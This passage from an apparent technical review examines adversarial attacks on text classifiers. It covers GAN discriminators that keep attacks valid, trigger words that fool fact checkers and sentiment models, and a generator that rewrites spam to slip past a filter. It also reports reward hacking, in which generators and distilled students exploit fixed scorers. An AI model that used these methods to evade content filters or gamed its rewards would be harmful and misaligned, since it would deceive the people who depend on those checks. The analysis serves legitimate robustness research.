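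Suppose the discriminator accepts 40 invalid texts. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the 200 valid positive texts, it accepts the other 190, so 83% of the texts it accepts are valid. If it instead makes the same mistake as the target on 160 of the 200, it accepts only 40 valid texts, and validity falls to 50%. If it shares all of the target's mistakes, it rejects every valid attack and accepts only invalid texts.

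For images, the hypothesis holds up fairly well. Song, Kushman and colleagues took images that had fooled one digit classifier, removed those that people judged invalid and gave the rest to five other classifiers, which labelled between 77% and 95% of them correctly. The classifiers' errors still overlapped more than chance would explain. For example, one classifier got 0.7% of ordinary digits wrong but 7.3% of these images.

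Text classifiers may share more of their mistakes. Song, Yu and colleagues found triggers that fooled a small recurrent network and tried them on BERT, a much larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the same movie reviews. BERT's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers also carried over between two classifiers of the same design trained on different sets of reviews, lowering accuracy by 18 to 34 points.

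However, unlike in the image experiment, people hadn't first removed the invalid texts. If a trigger really changed a review's sentiment, both classifiers were right to change their answers.

Ren and colleagues' discriminators face the same risk, because they learn from the same labelled reviews as the target. "Dull" is far more common in negative reviews, which may be why a classifier mislabels "not a dull minute in it". A simple discriminator for positive reviews could learn from the same data that "dull" is rare in praise, and so give this text a low score. It would then steer the generator away from a valid attack. Any mislabelled reviews in the data would also affect both the target and the discriminator.

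A discriminator is less prone to this problem than a second classifier, because its training pushes it to penalise "dull" only when the generator overuses the word. But the attack loss encourages that overuse, so the protection is partial. The roughly 75% validity in Ren and colleagues' experiment shows that shared mistakes didn't rule out valid attacks against their classifier. However, that classifier was weak enough that the generator could have exploited some of its mistakes even if the discriminators shared many others.

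One precaution would be to train the discriminators on labelled reviews that the target has never processed. Song, Kushman and colleagues did something similar with images. They trained the target classifiers only on each collection's training images, but also trained the GAN on the test images and, for house numbers, another 531,131 pictures. For reviews, separate data would probably reduce the overlap but not eliminate it, because the triggers that Song, Yu and colleagues found still worked on classifiers trained on a different collection.

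## What does validity cost in attack success?

Adding discriminators lowers the attack success rate of Ren and colleagues' generator by less than four percentage points on either collection of reviews. Most of the texts that succeeded without discriminators were invalid, so the attacker lost little by giving them up. Enforcing validity lowers the success rates of other attacks far more. How much of that drop is real depends on the rule used to enforce validity and on how often the classifier misjudges text that a person might plausibly write.

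### Counting only the valid attacks

Multiplying attack success by validity gives an estimate of the valid attack rate (the share of texts that both fool the classifier and keep their class), which Ren and colleagues don't report. On Rotten Tomatoes, the estimate is about 68% with discriminators (90.2% × 75%) and 14% without them (94.1% × 15%). On IMDB, the estimates are 69% and 11%.

The multiplication is exact if the judges read only reviews that had already fooled the classifier. If they read a random sample, it is exact only if validity and attack success are independent. They probably aren't, because a classifier that is usually right will misclassify valid attacks less often than invalid ones.

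This matters little here. With discriminators, 90.2% of reviews fool the classifier and 75% are valid, so between 65.2% and 75% do both. Without discriminators, the range is 9.1% to 15%. Even in the least favourable case, discriminators give a fourfold advantage on Rotten Tomatoes and more than a fivefold advantage on IMDB.

Ren and colleagues' definition of validity implies that 75% and 15% are themselves the valid attack rates, which would also make the advantage fivefold. But their results for an attack weight of 1 contradict that reading.

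Failed attacks are also much easier to discard than invalid ones. A computer can throw out every review that doesn't fool the classifier, and the system writes a new one in 0.014 seconds, but only a person can reliably throw out an invalid review. To get 1,000 valid attacks on Rotten Tomatoes with discriminators, the system has to write about 1,480 reviews, which takes 21 seconds, and a person has to read the 1,330 or so that fool the classifier. Without discriminators, the person has to read about 6,670. These estimates assume that the validity figures apply to reviews that fooled the classifier.

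### Raising the attack weight

With no attack loss, the pretrained generator fooled the classifier 10.3% of the time on Rotten Tomatoes and 20.1% on IMDB. Attack success was higher at every positive attack weight, and both success and perplexity rose with the weight. If the reported figures are logarithms, perplexity on Rotten Tomatoes rose from about 11 for the pretrained generator to 16 at a weight of 7. Ren and colleagues suggest that the attack loss distorts the text. The pretrained generator also had no discriminators, so comparing it with the other generators doesn't isolate the effect of the attack loss.

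Validity stayed above 70% at every positive weight Ren and colleagues report, so the estimated valid attack rate on Rotten Tomatoes rose from about 18% at a weight of 1 to 68% at a weight of 7. Their results don't show the eventual fall seen in the four-text example. Their classifier made so many mistakes that the rate may start to fall only at weights well above 7, but they don't report validity for any weight above 7.

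A low weight may be practical, since generating more reviews takes little computing time. At a weight of 1, the system would have to generate about 5,500 reviews to get 1,000 valid attacks, which would take a little over a minute. This again assumes that the judges read reviews that had fooled the classifier. If they read a random sample, the estimate is less certain, because about a quarter of the reviews were invalid and about a quarter fooled the classifier, and in the worst case these were the same reviews.

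### Triggers that negate the claim

Atanasova and colleagues give a clear example of attack success that was mostly spurious. They attacked a fact checker trained on FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence. The checker labels each claim as supported or refuted by the evidence, or as lacking enough information. They used a gradient search like that of Wallace and colleagues to look for single words that would change the label when placed in front of any claim of a given class. They ran six searches, one for each combination of a true label and a wrong one.

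The results use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's claims that the checker finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. The best triggers for making supported claims look refuted lowered F1 from 0.938 to 0.060 on average. The top three were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Eight of the 18 top triggers from all six searches were negations. A true claim with "nothing" in front of it is arguably false, so "refuted" may be the right answer.

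Atanasova and colleagues then added a second model, which rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The new search chose the word w that minimised

(e_w − e_a) · ∇L + (o_w − o_a) · ∇L′.

Here a is the current trigger, and e and o are a word's vectors in the fact checker and the similarity model. L is the attack loss, and L′ falls as the claim with the trigger gets closer in meaning to the original. The attack term had a weight of 0.6 and the similarity term 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to keep the word it started from.

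| True label | Wrong label sought | F1 with no trigger | F1, attack loss only | F1, similarity term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supported | refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| supported | not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| refuted | supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| refuted | not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| not enough information | refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
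| not enough information | supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

By the paper's main count, only one of the 18 top triggers was now a negation (two by the count in an appendix). It was "never", which by itself cut F1 on supported claims to 0.048. If the average of 0.702 covers ten triggers, the other nine averaged about 0.775, so they lowered F1 by only about 0.16 on average, compared with 0.88 for the original search.

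Most of the lost attack successes were probably never model errors. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody asked readers to label the claims with triggers in front. The similarity term may also have excluded some words that changed a claim's meaning without changing its label.

The table also suggests a real fault in the checker. Negating a false claim should make it true, so if the checker handled negation correctly, negations should move it from "refuted" to "supported" as easily as from "supported" to "refuted". But the top triggers for moving it from "refuted" to "supported" included no negations, and the best of them, "some", only lowered F1 to 0.687. The checker may simply have learned to associate negations with refuted claims. If so, when "nothing" is added to the front of a true claim, the checker gives the correct label for a bad reason, and a valid attack would have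 to use a true claim that contains a negation.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how much attack success is lost when claims must be valid. Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write whole claims from the evidence, using at least one trigger word. It wrote, for example, "Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, 61.6% to 38.4%", where the evidence gave those figures for Harris's victory. The evidence plainly refutes this claim, but the checker got it wrong.

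Annotators labelled 312 of these claims, and the F1 scores appear to be based on their labels. On claims that annotators considered supported, F1 was 0.486 with triggers from the first search and 0.617 with triggers from the second. The similarity term thus weakened the attack by about 0.13 F1 here, compared with 0.64 when the triggers were simply added to the front of existing claims. These figures are rough, because they rest on 39 and 67 claims and the annotators often disagreed about labels, leaving a third person to settle the disputes.

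### Strict rules can discard valid attacks

Morris and colleagues saw a similar loss in attack success when they tightened TextFooler's constraints, but many of the attacks they lost were probably valid. TextFooler accepts a replacement word if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's vector. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.) Morris and colleagues raised this threshold to 0.9 and also required a similarity of 0.98 between the vectors of the original and changed texts. They chose both thresholds by asking people when a change preserved the meaning. They also rejected any change that introduced an error detected by a grammar checker.

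On Rotten Tomatoes, attack success fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on four other datasets it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. But people's average agreement that the Rotten Tomatoes texts had kept their original meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 out of 5.

The rules about meaning caused nearly all of the drop in attack success. Without the grammar check, success on Rotten Tomatoes was still only 11.6%. Without the sentence rule it was 28.7%, and without the word rule it was 52.9%. A more thorough search didn't help much. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates many candidate texts, queried the classifier about 4,400 times per review instead of 27, yet succeeded only 12.0% of the time. Few synonyms that met the rules could change the label.

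From this, Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Validity is a looser standard than preserving both. TextFooler had a success rate of 86.6%, and Dyrmishi and colleagues measured its validity at 86%, so its valid attack rate is probably about 74%, whereas the strict version's can't have exceeded 10.6%. The two figures behind the 74% come from different classifiers, and Dyrmishi and colleagues used a wider range of reviews, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

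The strict rules are reasonable for someone who needs the new text to mean the same as the original, and Morris and colleagues say that some uses need looser rules. A defender who only needs correct labels gives up a lot of attack success by using the strict rules to get them.

Limiting the number of changed words may also reduce attack success for little gain in validity. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the expected label. Heavily edited reviews did look more suspicious, so a limit should make the texts more natural, but it won't reliably make them more valid.

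A class-specific discriminator is less strict than Morris and colleagues' rules. It requires a review to resemble praise in general, but not to keep the meaning of a particular original. This may be one reason why the discriminators reduced attack success so little in Ren and colleagues' work.

### How many published attacks survive human checking?

The best-known figure comes from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021). Wang, Xu and colleagues ran many published attacks on a standard set of language tasks and rejected about 90% of the resulting texts for failing at least one of several checks. They say the rejected texts changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their own breakdown shows that people never read most of those texts.

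Five attacks edited words in movie-review sentences. An automatic check removed 62% of the resulting texts because they didn't also fool two other models, and a second check removed 16% for changing more than 15% of the words. The remaining 22% went to annotators. A text passed if at least four out of five annotators gave it the original label, and 47% of these passed. On the other four tasks, between 29% and 42% passed. Individual annotators correctly labeled 89% of unaltered movie-review sentences, so perhaps nine in ten of those would have met the same standard.

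Annotators passed 78% of the movie-review sentences they saw from TextBugger, compared with 37% of those from TextFooler. TextBugger relies on misspellings such as "fo01ish", which readers can usually still understand.

TextFooler's 37% is far below the 86% that Dyrmishi and colleagues' readers gave it. The four-out-of-five rule explains some of the gap. The requirement to fool several models may also have made the remaining texts less valid. If an edit turns praise into criticism, every good classifier will change its answer, whereas a valid attack may exploit a weakness that only one classifier has. Selecting attacks that work on many classifiers can therefore favor keyword flips.

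Two studies from 2026 checked claims that language models had rewritten to mislead fact checkers. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested 23 persuasion techniques. An annotator checked 30 rewritten claims for each technique. The researchers dropped the eight techniques that preserved the true label 80% of the time or less. The other 15 preserved it 90% of the time on average. That figure is probably a little high, because they used the same claims to choose the techniques and to score them.

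In the newer study, *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrite each of 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, while the evidence gave the year as 2007. Mistral-7B's version included the correct year. The fact checker no longer refuted the claim, so the attack counted as a success, although the false statement was gone.

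Two experts judged a sample of 400 rewrites. The reported accuracy figures imply that they found the original false claim intact in 180 of them, or 45%.

| Study | Texts that people checked | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | word edits to movie-review sentences, after automatic filters | four of five annotators give the original label | 47% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | word edits to reviews | a reader gives the expected label | 72% |
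| Fazla and colleagues | word edits to fact-checking texts | the original meaning survives | 7% |
| Leite and colleagues | claims rewritten with the 15 chosen techniques | an annotator gives the original label | 90% |
| Cen and colleagues | false claims rewritten by language models | the original false claim survives | 45% |

The standards differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. Even within Cen and colleagues' experiment, requiring validity ruled out anywhere from about a tenth of the successful attacks to nearly all of them. They counted the successful attacks that preserved the false claim with an automatic check, which agreed with the experts 87.5% of the time. When Mistral-7B left out or weakened details, it fooled one fact checker 78.4% of the time, but the valid attack rate was 0.27%. When GPT-4.1 made claims more complex, it fooled another checker 57.1% of the time,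 and the valid attack rate was 51.7%. Mistral-7B's complex rewrites had a higher attack success rate, 90.0%, but a valid attack rate of only 15.1%.

### A better classifier leaves less room

A valid attack requires a classifier error, so no valid attack could succeed against a classifier that always gave the same label as human readers. The measured attack success rate against it could still be high, because every invalid text it labelled correctly would count as a successful attack.

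The next table uses the four-text example to show what happens in between. The attack weight stays at 5 and the discriminator's penalty is unchanged, but the classifier now judges the two harder positive reviews more accurately. It still gives "a bad, bad film" a 99% probability of being negative.

| Probability of "negative" for "a quietly devastating film" | Probability of "negative" for "not a dull minute in it" | Attack success rate | Valid attack rate |
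|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 85% | 81% |
| 20% | 55% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% | over 99% | 0% |

Once the classifier classifies "not a dull minute in it" correctly, no valid attack is left, and the generator switches to the insult. Attack success is highest against the best classifier, but every success there is invalid. Lowering the attack weight to 1 would reduce the insult's share to about 3%, but it wouldn't create any valid attacks, so requiring validity at that point would reduce attack success to zero.

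Cen and colleagues' results partly follow this pattern. They gave the same rewrites to two fact checkers, one based on BERT and one on the larger Gemma-7B. The Gemma checker was better at the original task, correctly refuting 375 of the 400 false claims, compared with 331 for BERT. Averaged over the ten combinations of language model and rewriting method, the attacks fooled the Gemma checker almost as often as the BERT checker (35% versus 40%), but the average valid attack rate was much lower for Gemma (4.8% versus 14.0%).

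They also took 40 invalid successes, 20 for each checker, and had GPT-4.1 restore the original false claims with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the automatic validity check, but only nine still fooled the checker they had fooled before, seven against BERT and two against Gemma. A small sample from two checkers can't establish a general rule, but most of these attacks depended on having changed the claim.

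The rewriting models couldn't adapt to a stronger checker because they had no access to the checkers' answers, but Fazla and colleagues' attack could. On propaganda detection, it succeeded 97% of the time against both a small recurrent network and a larger, adversarially trained model. However, the average similarity to the original texts, as measured automatically, fell from 0.80 against the small network to 0.55 against the larger model. Similarity was also lower against the larger model on three of the other four tasks. It was slightly higher on fact checking, but that is the task where human judges found that few texts had kept their meaning.

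A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still have weaknesses. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' tests, the ELECTRA model correctly labelled 97.1% of ordinary movie-review sentences but only 58.6% of adversarial ones. Many of its errors were therefore on valid but unusual text, including sentences with misspellings or irrelevant web addresses. A discriminator would train a generator to avoid such text, because real reviews seldom look like that.

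Ren and colleagues' classifier mislabelled real reviews about ten times as often as ELECTRA did, so the small loss of attack success they measured may not carry over to a stronger classifier. Against a classifier like ELECTRA, a generator with the same discriminators and attack weight would have to give up much of its attack success or write more invalid reviews.

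## Why keep training the discriminator during the attack?

A discriminator that is trained once and then frozen, like the target classifier, has only learned to detect the faults that the generator had before the attack began. Using its score as a fixed penalty would still be simpler, because training a discriminator alongside the generator is slow and often unstable.

In the four-text example, suppose the pretrained generator writes the four reviews at their real frequencies, so "a bad, bad film" makes up 0.1% of its output. The best discriminator then gives every text a 50% probability of being real. If it stays frozen, it will still give "a bad, bad film" 50% after the attack loss has trained the generator to write nothing else. An updated discriminator would give the phrase only 0.2% by the time the phrase made up half of the output.

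The difference also appears in the formulas. With the log-odds loss, the best updated discriminator adds E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))] to the generator's loss, which rises as the generator overuses a text. A discriminator frozen against the pretrained generator's distribution, q₀, adds

E_q[log(q₀(x)/p(x))].

The generator can't change q₀, so every text now has a fixed penalty. The generator minimizes its loss by finding the text with the best combined score and writing it every time.

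### A spam rewriter with a fixed judge

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) trained a generator against two fixed models. The generator rewrote spam messages to get them past the target classifier, a naive Bayes spam filter with 96.0% accuracy. The messages came from a collection of about 34,000 emails associated with the energy company Enron, roughly half of them spam. Wong cut or padded each message to 30 words and limited the vocabulary to 4,628 words.

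The other model, which Wong calls the "impartial judge", was an autoencoder trained to reproduce these emails. Its encoder turned the original message x and the rewritten message x′ into vectors, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors measured how much of the meaning had survived. The generator's reward was

R = λ·P(not spam | x′) + (1 − λ)·similarity(x, x′).

Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95. The generator was trained with reinforcement learning, so the attack needed the filter's probabilities but not its weights.

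Early in training, the generator made some sensible edits. In one message about winning a prize, it removed "prize" and added "international", which is more typical of Enron's legitimate email. This raised the filter's probability of "not spam" from about 3 in a billion to 190 in a billion. Many edits made similar improvements, which were large in relative terms but far too small to get the message past the filter.

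Later the generator's output drifted away from the original messages. A message that began "winning notifications!!! easy way lottery agency number" became one about "our teens health health promotions". The generator also learned to earn a high reward by stringing together words from office email, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson tiger fda fda bids". Wong calls this language "Enronese" and the behaviour reward hacking, earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

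The reward formula makes this almost inevitable. When λ is 0.9, full acceptance by the filter adds 0.9 to the reward, while reducing the message's similarity from one to zero lowers it by only 0.1. Even with equal weights, Enron-style text that the filter accepts gets a higher reward than a perfect copy that it rejects, as long as the text's similarity stays above zero.

The formula also uses the filter's probability rather than its logarithm, so careful edits barely raised the generator's reward. Removing "prize" raised it by less than a millionth, although the same edit would have lowered Ren and colleagues' attack loss by about 4.

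Lowd and Meek's spammers also exploited words that the filter trusted, but they kept the advertisement, while Wong's generator replaced it. A message made up of "hourahead" and "fda" contains no advertisement, so "not spam" is arguably the right label.

In every run, the output collapsed into repetitive, nearly meaningless words within one to four passes through the training messages. Adjusting the learning rate didn't help. Wong then trained on only the 171 spam messages that the filter was least sure about, but these runs collapsed too. One rewritten message went from a 0.8% to a 98.4% probability of "not spam", though part of it reads "am kind of of president - president president ceo".

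The collapse seems more likely to have come from useful rewards being too rare, which Wong suggests, than from the instability of GAN-style training, which Wong also blames. Only the generator was learning, so the collapse can't have come from two networks reacting to each other. Wong also suggests adding a true discriminator that keeps learning to tell human messages from generated ones.

The experiment also had no comparison run with an updated judge, and its judge measured similarity to the original, not realism. It shows a generator exploiting fixed scores, but not that updating the judge would have stopped it. An updated discriminator would probably soon have learned to reject "anderson anderson". But if it had learned from all the Enron emails, the generator could have switched to fluent office email. To prevent that, the discriminator's real examples would have had to be spam.

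### The same discriminator, frozen and updated

An experiment on large language models directly compares a fixed score with a moving one. The other recent experiments described below concern the same choice. None of these experiments attacks a text classifier or measures whether a text keeps its class.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models ("students") to imitate a larger one (the "teacher"), GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's written answers. The student acts as the generator. The discriminator gives each answer a score, D, and learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's by minimising

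−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The student learns by reinforcement learning to write answers with higher scores.

In the frozen version, Ye and colleagues first trained the student on the teacher's answers. They then trained the discriminator on the student's output, froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test questions. When they kept updating the discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

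Ye and colleagues report "no sign of reward hacking" in the updated version, which is a little generous. All five students they trained this way wrote answers 11% to 36% longer on the main test than before, even though they only reported saved versions of each model whose answers were of acceptable length. Updating the discriminator appears to have limited the lengthening without eliminating it. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model might also have helped the frozen version, since the penalty's weight was only 0.001.

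*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of failure more precisely, using Game24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A critic, a network that estimates how good a solution is, guided the model that wrote the solutions. When the critic was frozen, its average score rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, while the share of correct solutions fell from 78% to zero. Refitting the critic after every step kept its scores realistic. Training the critic on more data before freezing it didn't prevent the failure.

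A program can check whether a solution to the puzzle is correct, but adversarial text has no such check. A discriminator can learn from fresh examples only that the generator wrote them, not whether a reader would call them positive.

A fixed reward model can be harder to exploit if it is first trained on adversarial examples. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained with such reward models moved less far from their starting point, and another language model preferred their answers. However, the Game24 result suggests that this benefit may not last under heavy optimisation.

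### Remembering old mistakes

An updated discriminator can also forget what it learned earlier. Suppose a generator overuses "bad" until the discriminator penalises it, and then switches to "dull". If the discriminator learns only from the latest reviews, it may stop penalising "bad", and the generator can eventually go back to it.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on Ye and colleagues' method. The researchers kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learned only from its newest answers.

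Suppose a discriminator checks only for the word "bad", which occurs in 1% of real positive reviews. The word used to occur in half of the generated reviews, but the generator has now brought that down to 1%. If the discriminator's generated examples are all new, it gives a review containing "bad" a 50% probability of being real. If half of them come from the older reviews, the probability is only about 4%. That penalty is too harsh for the current generator, but it discourages the generator from overusing "bad" again. Ma and colleagues describe including older reviews as accepting some bias in exchange for a steadier reward.

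Students trained with the pool scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher on average than those trained without it, depending on the student and on which language model judged the answers. A score of 50 would mean parity with the reference answers. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it. Its accuracy averaged about 90% in both runs, so the students remained far from the theoretical end point, where the discriminator can only guess.

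*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also calls this kind of forgetting a common failure and counters it with a store of recent outputs. The method trains language models with both an automatic check for correct answers and a discriminator that compares their answers with human ones. The discriminator is trained only on answers that pass the check, so that its training doesn't focus on rejecting obviously wrong ones. An attack on a text classifier could likewise train the discriminator only on texts that fool the classifier, since only their validity matters.

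There is also evidence against continual updating. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used no discriminator. It collected the student's answers once, before training, and paired them with the teacher's. It then trained the student to make the teacher's answers more likely relative to its own original ones. The results matched or beat Ye and colleagues' published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, and training took about four hours instead of 40.

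Chen and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the old answers with newer ones partway through. One student's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 when they did this after 100 steps, and to 47.8 when they did it after 200. They suggest that the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so the student learned less from the contrast.

This is a good reason to doubt that imitation requires training the discriminator continually. It is weaker evidence about adversarial text, because Chen and colleagues trained their student only to imitate. An attack loss keeps pushing the generator towards new mistakes, and answers collected before the attack can't include them.

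### A discriminator alongside another reward

The closest parallel to combining an attack loss with a discriminator comes from music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. When the main reward was how well the chords fitted the melody, the model learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system trained this way "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

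Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with those in real songs, and kept updating it. In simulations, the chords became more varied and still fitted the melody. When they removed only the discriminator's reward, the repetition returned, even though the model still had a KL penalty, a direct reward for variety and a rule against repeating a chord too often. Twelve experienced musicians rated the full system above the earlier one for speed of adaptation and sense of control, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

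This supports using a discriminator to limit how much a model exploits another reward. It doesn't test a frozen discriminator, and the two rewards were easier to reconcile than those in an attack. Real accompaniments usually fit their melodies, so chords can satisfy both rewards, whereas real positive reviews usually don't fool a sentiment classifier. Wu and colleagues could also leave the melody out of the discriminator's input because the other reward covered it. An attack loss pushes text away from the intended class, so the discriminator has to enforce that class.

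*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) uses a discriminator for a different task, finding errors in the steps of a mathematical argument, and trains it together with the model that writes the arguments. This raised scores on a mathematics competition by 7.3 points for one reasoning model and 10.0 for another, compared with strong reinforcement learning baselines.

### Keeping the two networks in balance

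Updating the discriminator during the attack works only if neither network becomes much stronger than the other. If the discriminator rejects all generated text with near certainty, the original GAN loss, which Ren and colleagues used, gives the generator almost no gradient.

Wu and colleagues therefore updated their discriminator only when its recent reward to the model, −log(1 − D), averaged more than 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to the discriminator giving the generated chords roughly a 63% probability of being real. Otherwise they kept the discriminator frozen until the average reward rose above 1.

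A discriminator that learns too slowly causes the opposite problem. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one discriminator update per generator update can leave the reward noisy and easy to exploit. Its remedies include extra discriminator updates, a store of earlier examples and a cap on extreme rewards. The best ratio of updates seems to depend on the system.

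Ye and colleagues measured how much the balance between the student and the discriminator matters. Their student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 on the main test, compared with 49.2 for a student trained only to reproduce the teacher's answers. Without early training for the discriminator, the score fell to 49.0, which erased the adversarial method's advantage. Without early training for the student, it fell to 49.7. Using a larger discriminator also lowered the score. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size, but 47.8 with one of 7 billion.

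### Detecting blur instead of reading

A discriminator may also become too strong by learning only to detect the blur that the Gumbel-softmax introduces.

*TextKD-GAN* (Haidar and Rezagholizadeh, 2019) illustrates this with a language of two words. Real text is always at (1, 0) or (0, 1), but a generator with soft outputs can produce any point on the line between them, such as (0.9, 0.1). A discriminator that rejects everything except the two end points will be almost perfect.

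Such a discriminator wouldn't improve validity. It would push the generator to put more weight on a single word, but "bad" with a weight of 100% would pass just as easily as "riveting". Once the generator put enough weight on one word, the discriminator might have to start comparing the words themselves, unless its gradients had already become too weak to move the generator that far.

Like Kusner and Hernández-Lobato, Haidar and Rezagholizadeh address this by blurring the real text as well. They pass each real sentence through an autoencoder and give the discriminator the autoencoder's soft output instead of the exact sentence. *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation* (2019) proposes the same thing. On a collection of simple sentences, the change raised a standard score for the share of short character sequences that also occurred in real text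 from 0.30 to 0.38. On more varied sentences, the score rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. The output was still poor, with sentences such as "A woman is sleeping at the brick".

Another option is to compare codes for whole sentences. In *Adversarial Text Generation Without Reinforcement Learning*, Donahue and Rumshisky (2018) trained a GAN on such codes and asked two people to compare its sentences with real ones. The raters judged 44% of the GAN's sentences to be at least as realistic as the real sentence, compared with 53% for an ordinary language model. Using codes avoids the blur, but the discriminator never receives the finished sentence, so it can't penalise a "bad" that the decoder introduces when it turns the code into words.

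### Text GANs and ordinary language models

*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) estimated the probabilities that several text GANs gave to text, and also found that the GANs performed substantially worse than the best language models of the time.

Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, took more care than most to give each method a fair chance. They tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each model, then retrained the best version seven times, because a GAN's results could depend heavily on its random starting point. They had people rate the sentences from 1 to 5 for grammar and clarity. To measure variety as well as quality, they also trained a new language model on each system's output and tested how well it predicted real sentences.

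| System | Human rating (higher is better) | Error in predicting real sentences (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 4.27 | not reported |
| Ordinary language model | 3.37 | 80.3 |
| Best-rated GAN, trained by reinforcement learning | 3.49 | 94.6 |
| GAN with soft outputs, recurrent generator | 1.40 | 2,273 |
| GAN with soft outputs, convolutional generator | 1.88 | 4,000 |

No GAN was convincingly better than the language model. The best-rated GAN's small lead was within the variation between runs, and its output was less useful for predicting real sentences, probably because it was less varied. On a separate measure of distance from real text, the best results came from the lowest generator learning rate after pretraining, which amounts to almost no GAN training.

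The GANs with soft outputs did far worse, as expected from the blur problem. But they also weren't pretrained, which Semeniuta and colleagues consider a possible reason for the gap. They didn't test the Gumbel-softmax, and Ren and colleagues' generator was pretrained, so the low ratings may not apply to it.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why GANs haven't done better. Suppose a discriminator f flags generated texts more often than real ones, and call the difference between the two rates a. The generator's distribution q can then absorb the discriminator directly:

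q′(x) ∝ q(x)·e^(−a·f(x)).

They prove that this reduces the loss, the average negative log-probability of the real training texts, by at least a²/2. If a discriminator flags every review containing "bad", and the word occurs in 50% of generated reviews and 1% of real ones, then a is 0.49. One step cuts the share of generated reviews containing "bad" to about 38% and lowers the loss by at least 0.12. Ordinary language model training lowers the loss directly, without first finding a discriminator.

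The same calculation explains why a system that uses a discriminator has to keep updating it. After the first step, "bad" is still far too common, but the difference between the two rates has changed, and another word may now be a better clue. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues look for a new discriminator after every step and stop only when they can no longer find one that does much better than chance.

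For adversarial text, the attack loss keeps undoing this progress, so the search for new clues may never end. Ren and colleagues compared updated discriminators with no discriminators. They didn't test discriminators that were trained on the pretrained generator's reviews and then frozen before the attack. That test would have measured how much of the gain in validity came from continued updating.

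## What can take a discriminator's place?

A discriminator takes time to train and can make training unstable, so many attacks use other methods to prevent invalid text. Almost all of these methods start from a text that people have already labeled and are designed to keep that label correct after the text is rewritten. The table lists what each method mainly protects.

| Guard | What it measures | Intended class | Naturalness | Closeness to an original |
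|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific discriminator | resemblance to real texts of one class | yes | yes | no |
| Softened attack loss | confidence of the classifier in the wrong class | indirectly | no | no |
| Language-model penalty | how well a language model predicts the text | no | yes | no |
| Similarity score | distance between the vectors of two texts | weakly | no | yes |
| Entailment model | whether the original implies the rewrite | against reversals | no | partly |
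| Large language model as checker | whatever its instructions ask for | if asked | if asked | if asked |

### Four changes to an autoencoder

*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) attacked sentiment classifiers without a discriminator. Its generator was an autoencoder that rewrote Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. The generator's loss had a reconstruction term, an attack loss and a similarity term, which compared the average word vector of the original with that of the rewrite. As printed, the similarity term would reward rewrites that differ from the original, presumably because of a sign error. The Gumbel-softmax carried gradients back from the frozen target classifier, as in Ren and colleagues' system. The main target was a recurrent network that labelled 96.8% of ordinary reviews correctly, so it was much stronger than Ren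 and colleagues' classifier.

The attack loss was also more aggressive. It was the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, so it falls by 2.3 with each tenfold drop in that probability. Unlike Ren and colleagues' attack loss, which levels off near zero, it has no lower bound, so one more strong word always lowers it.

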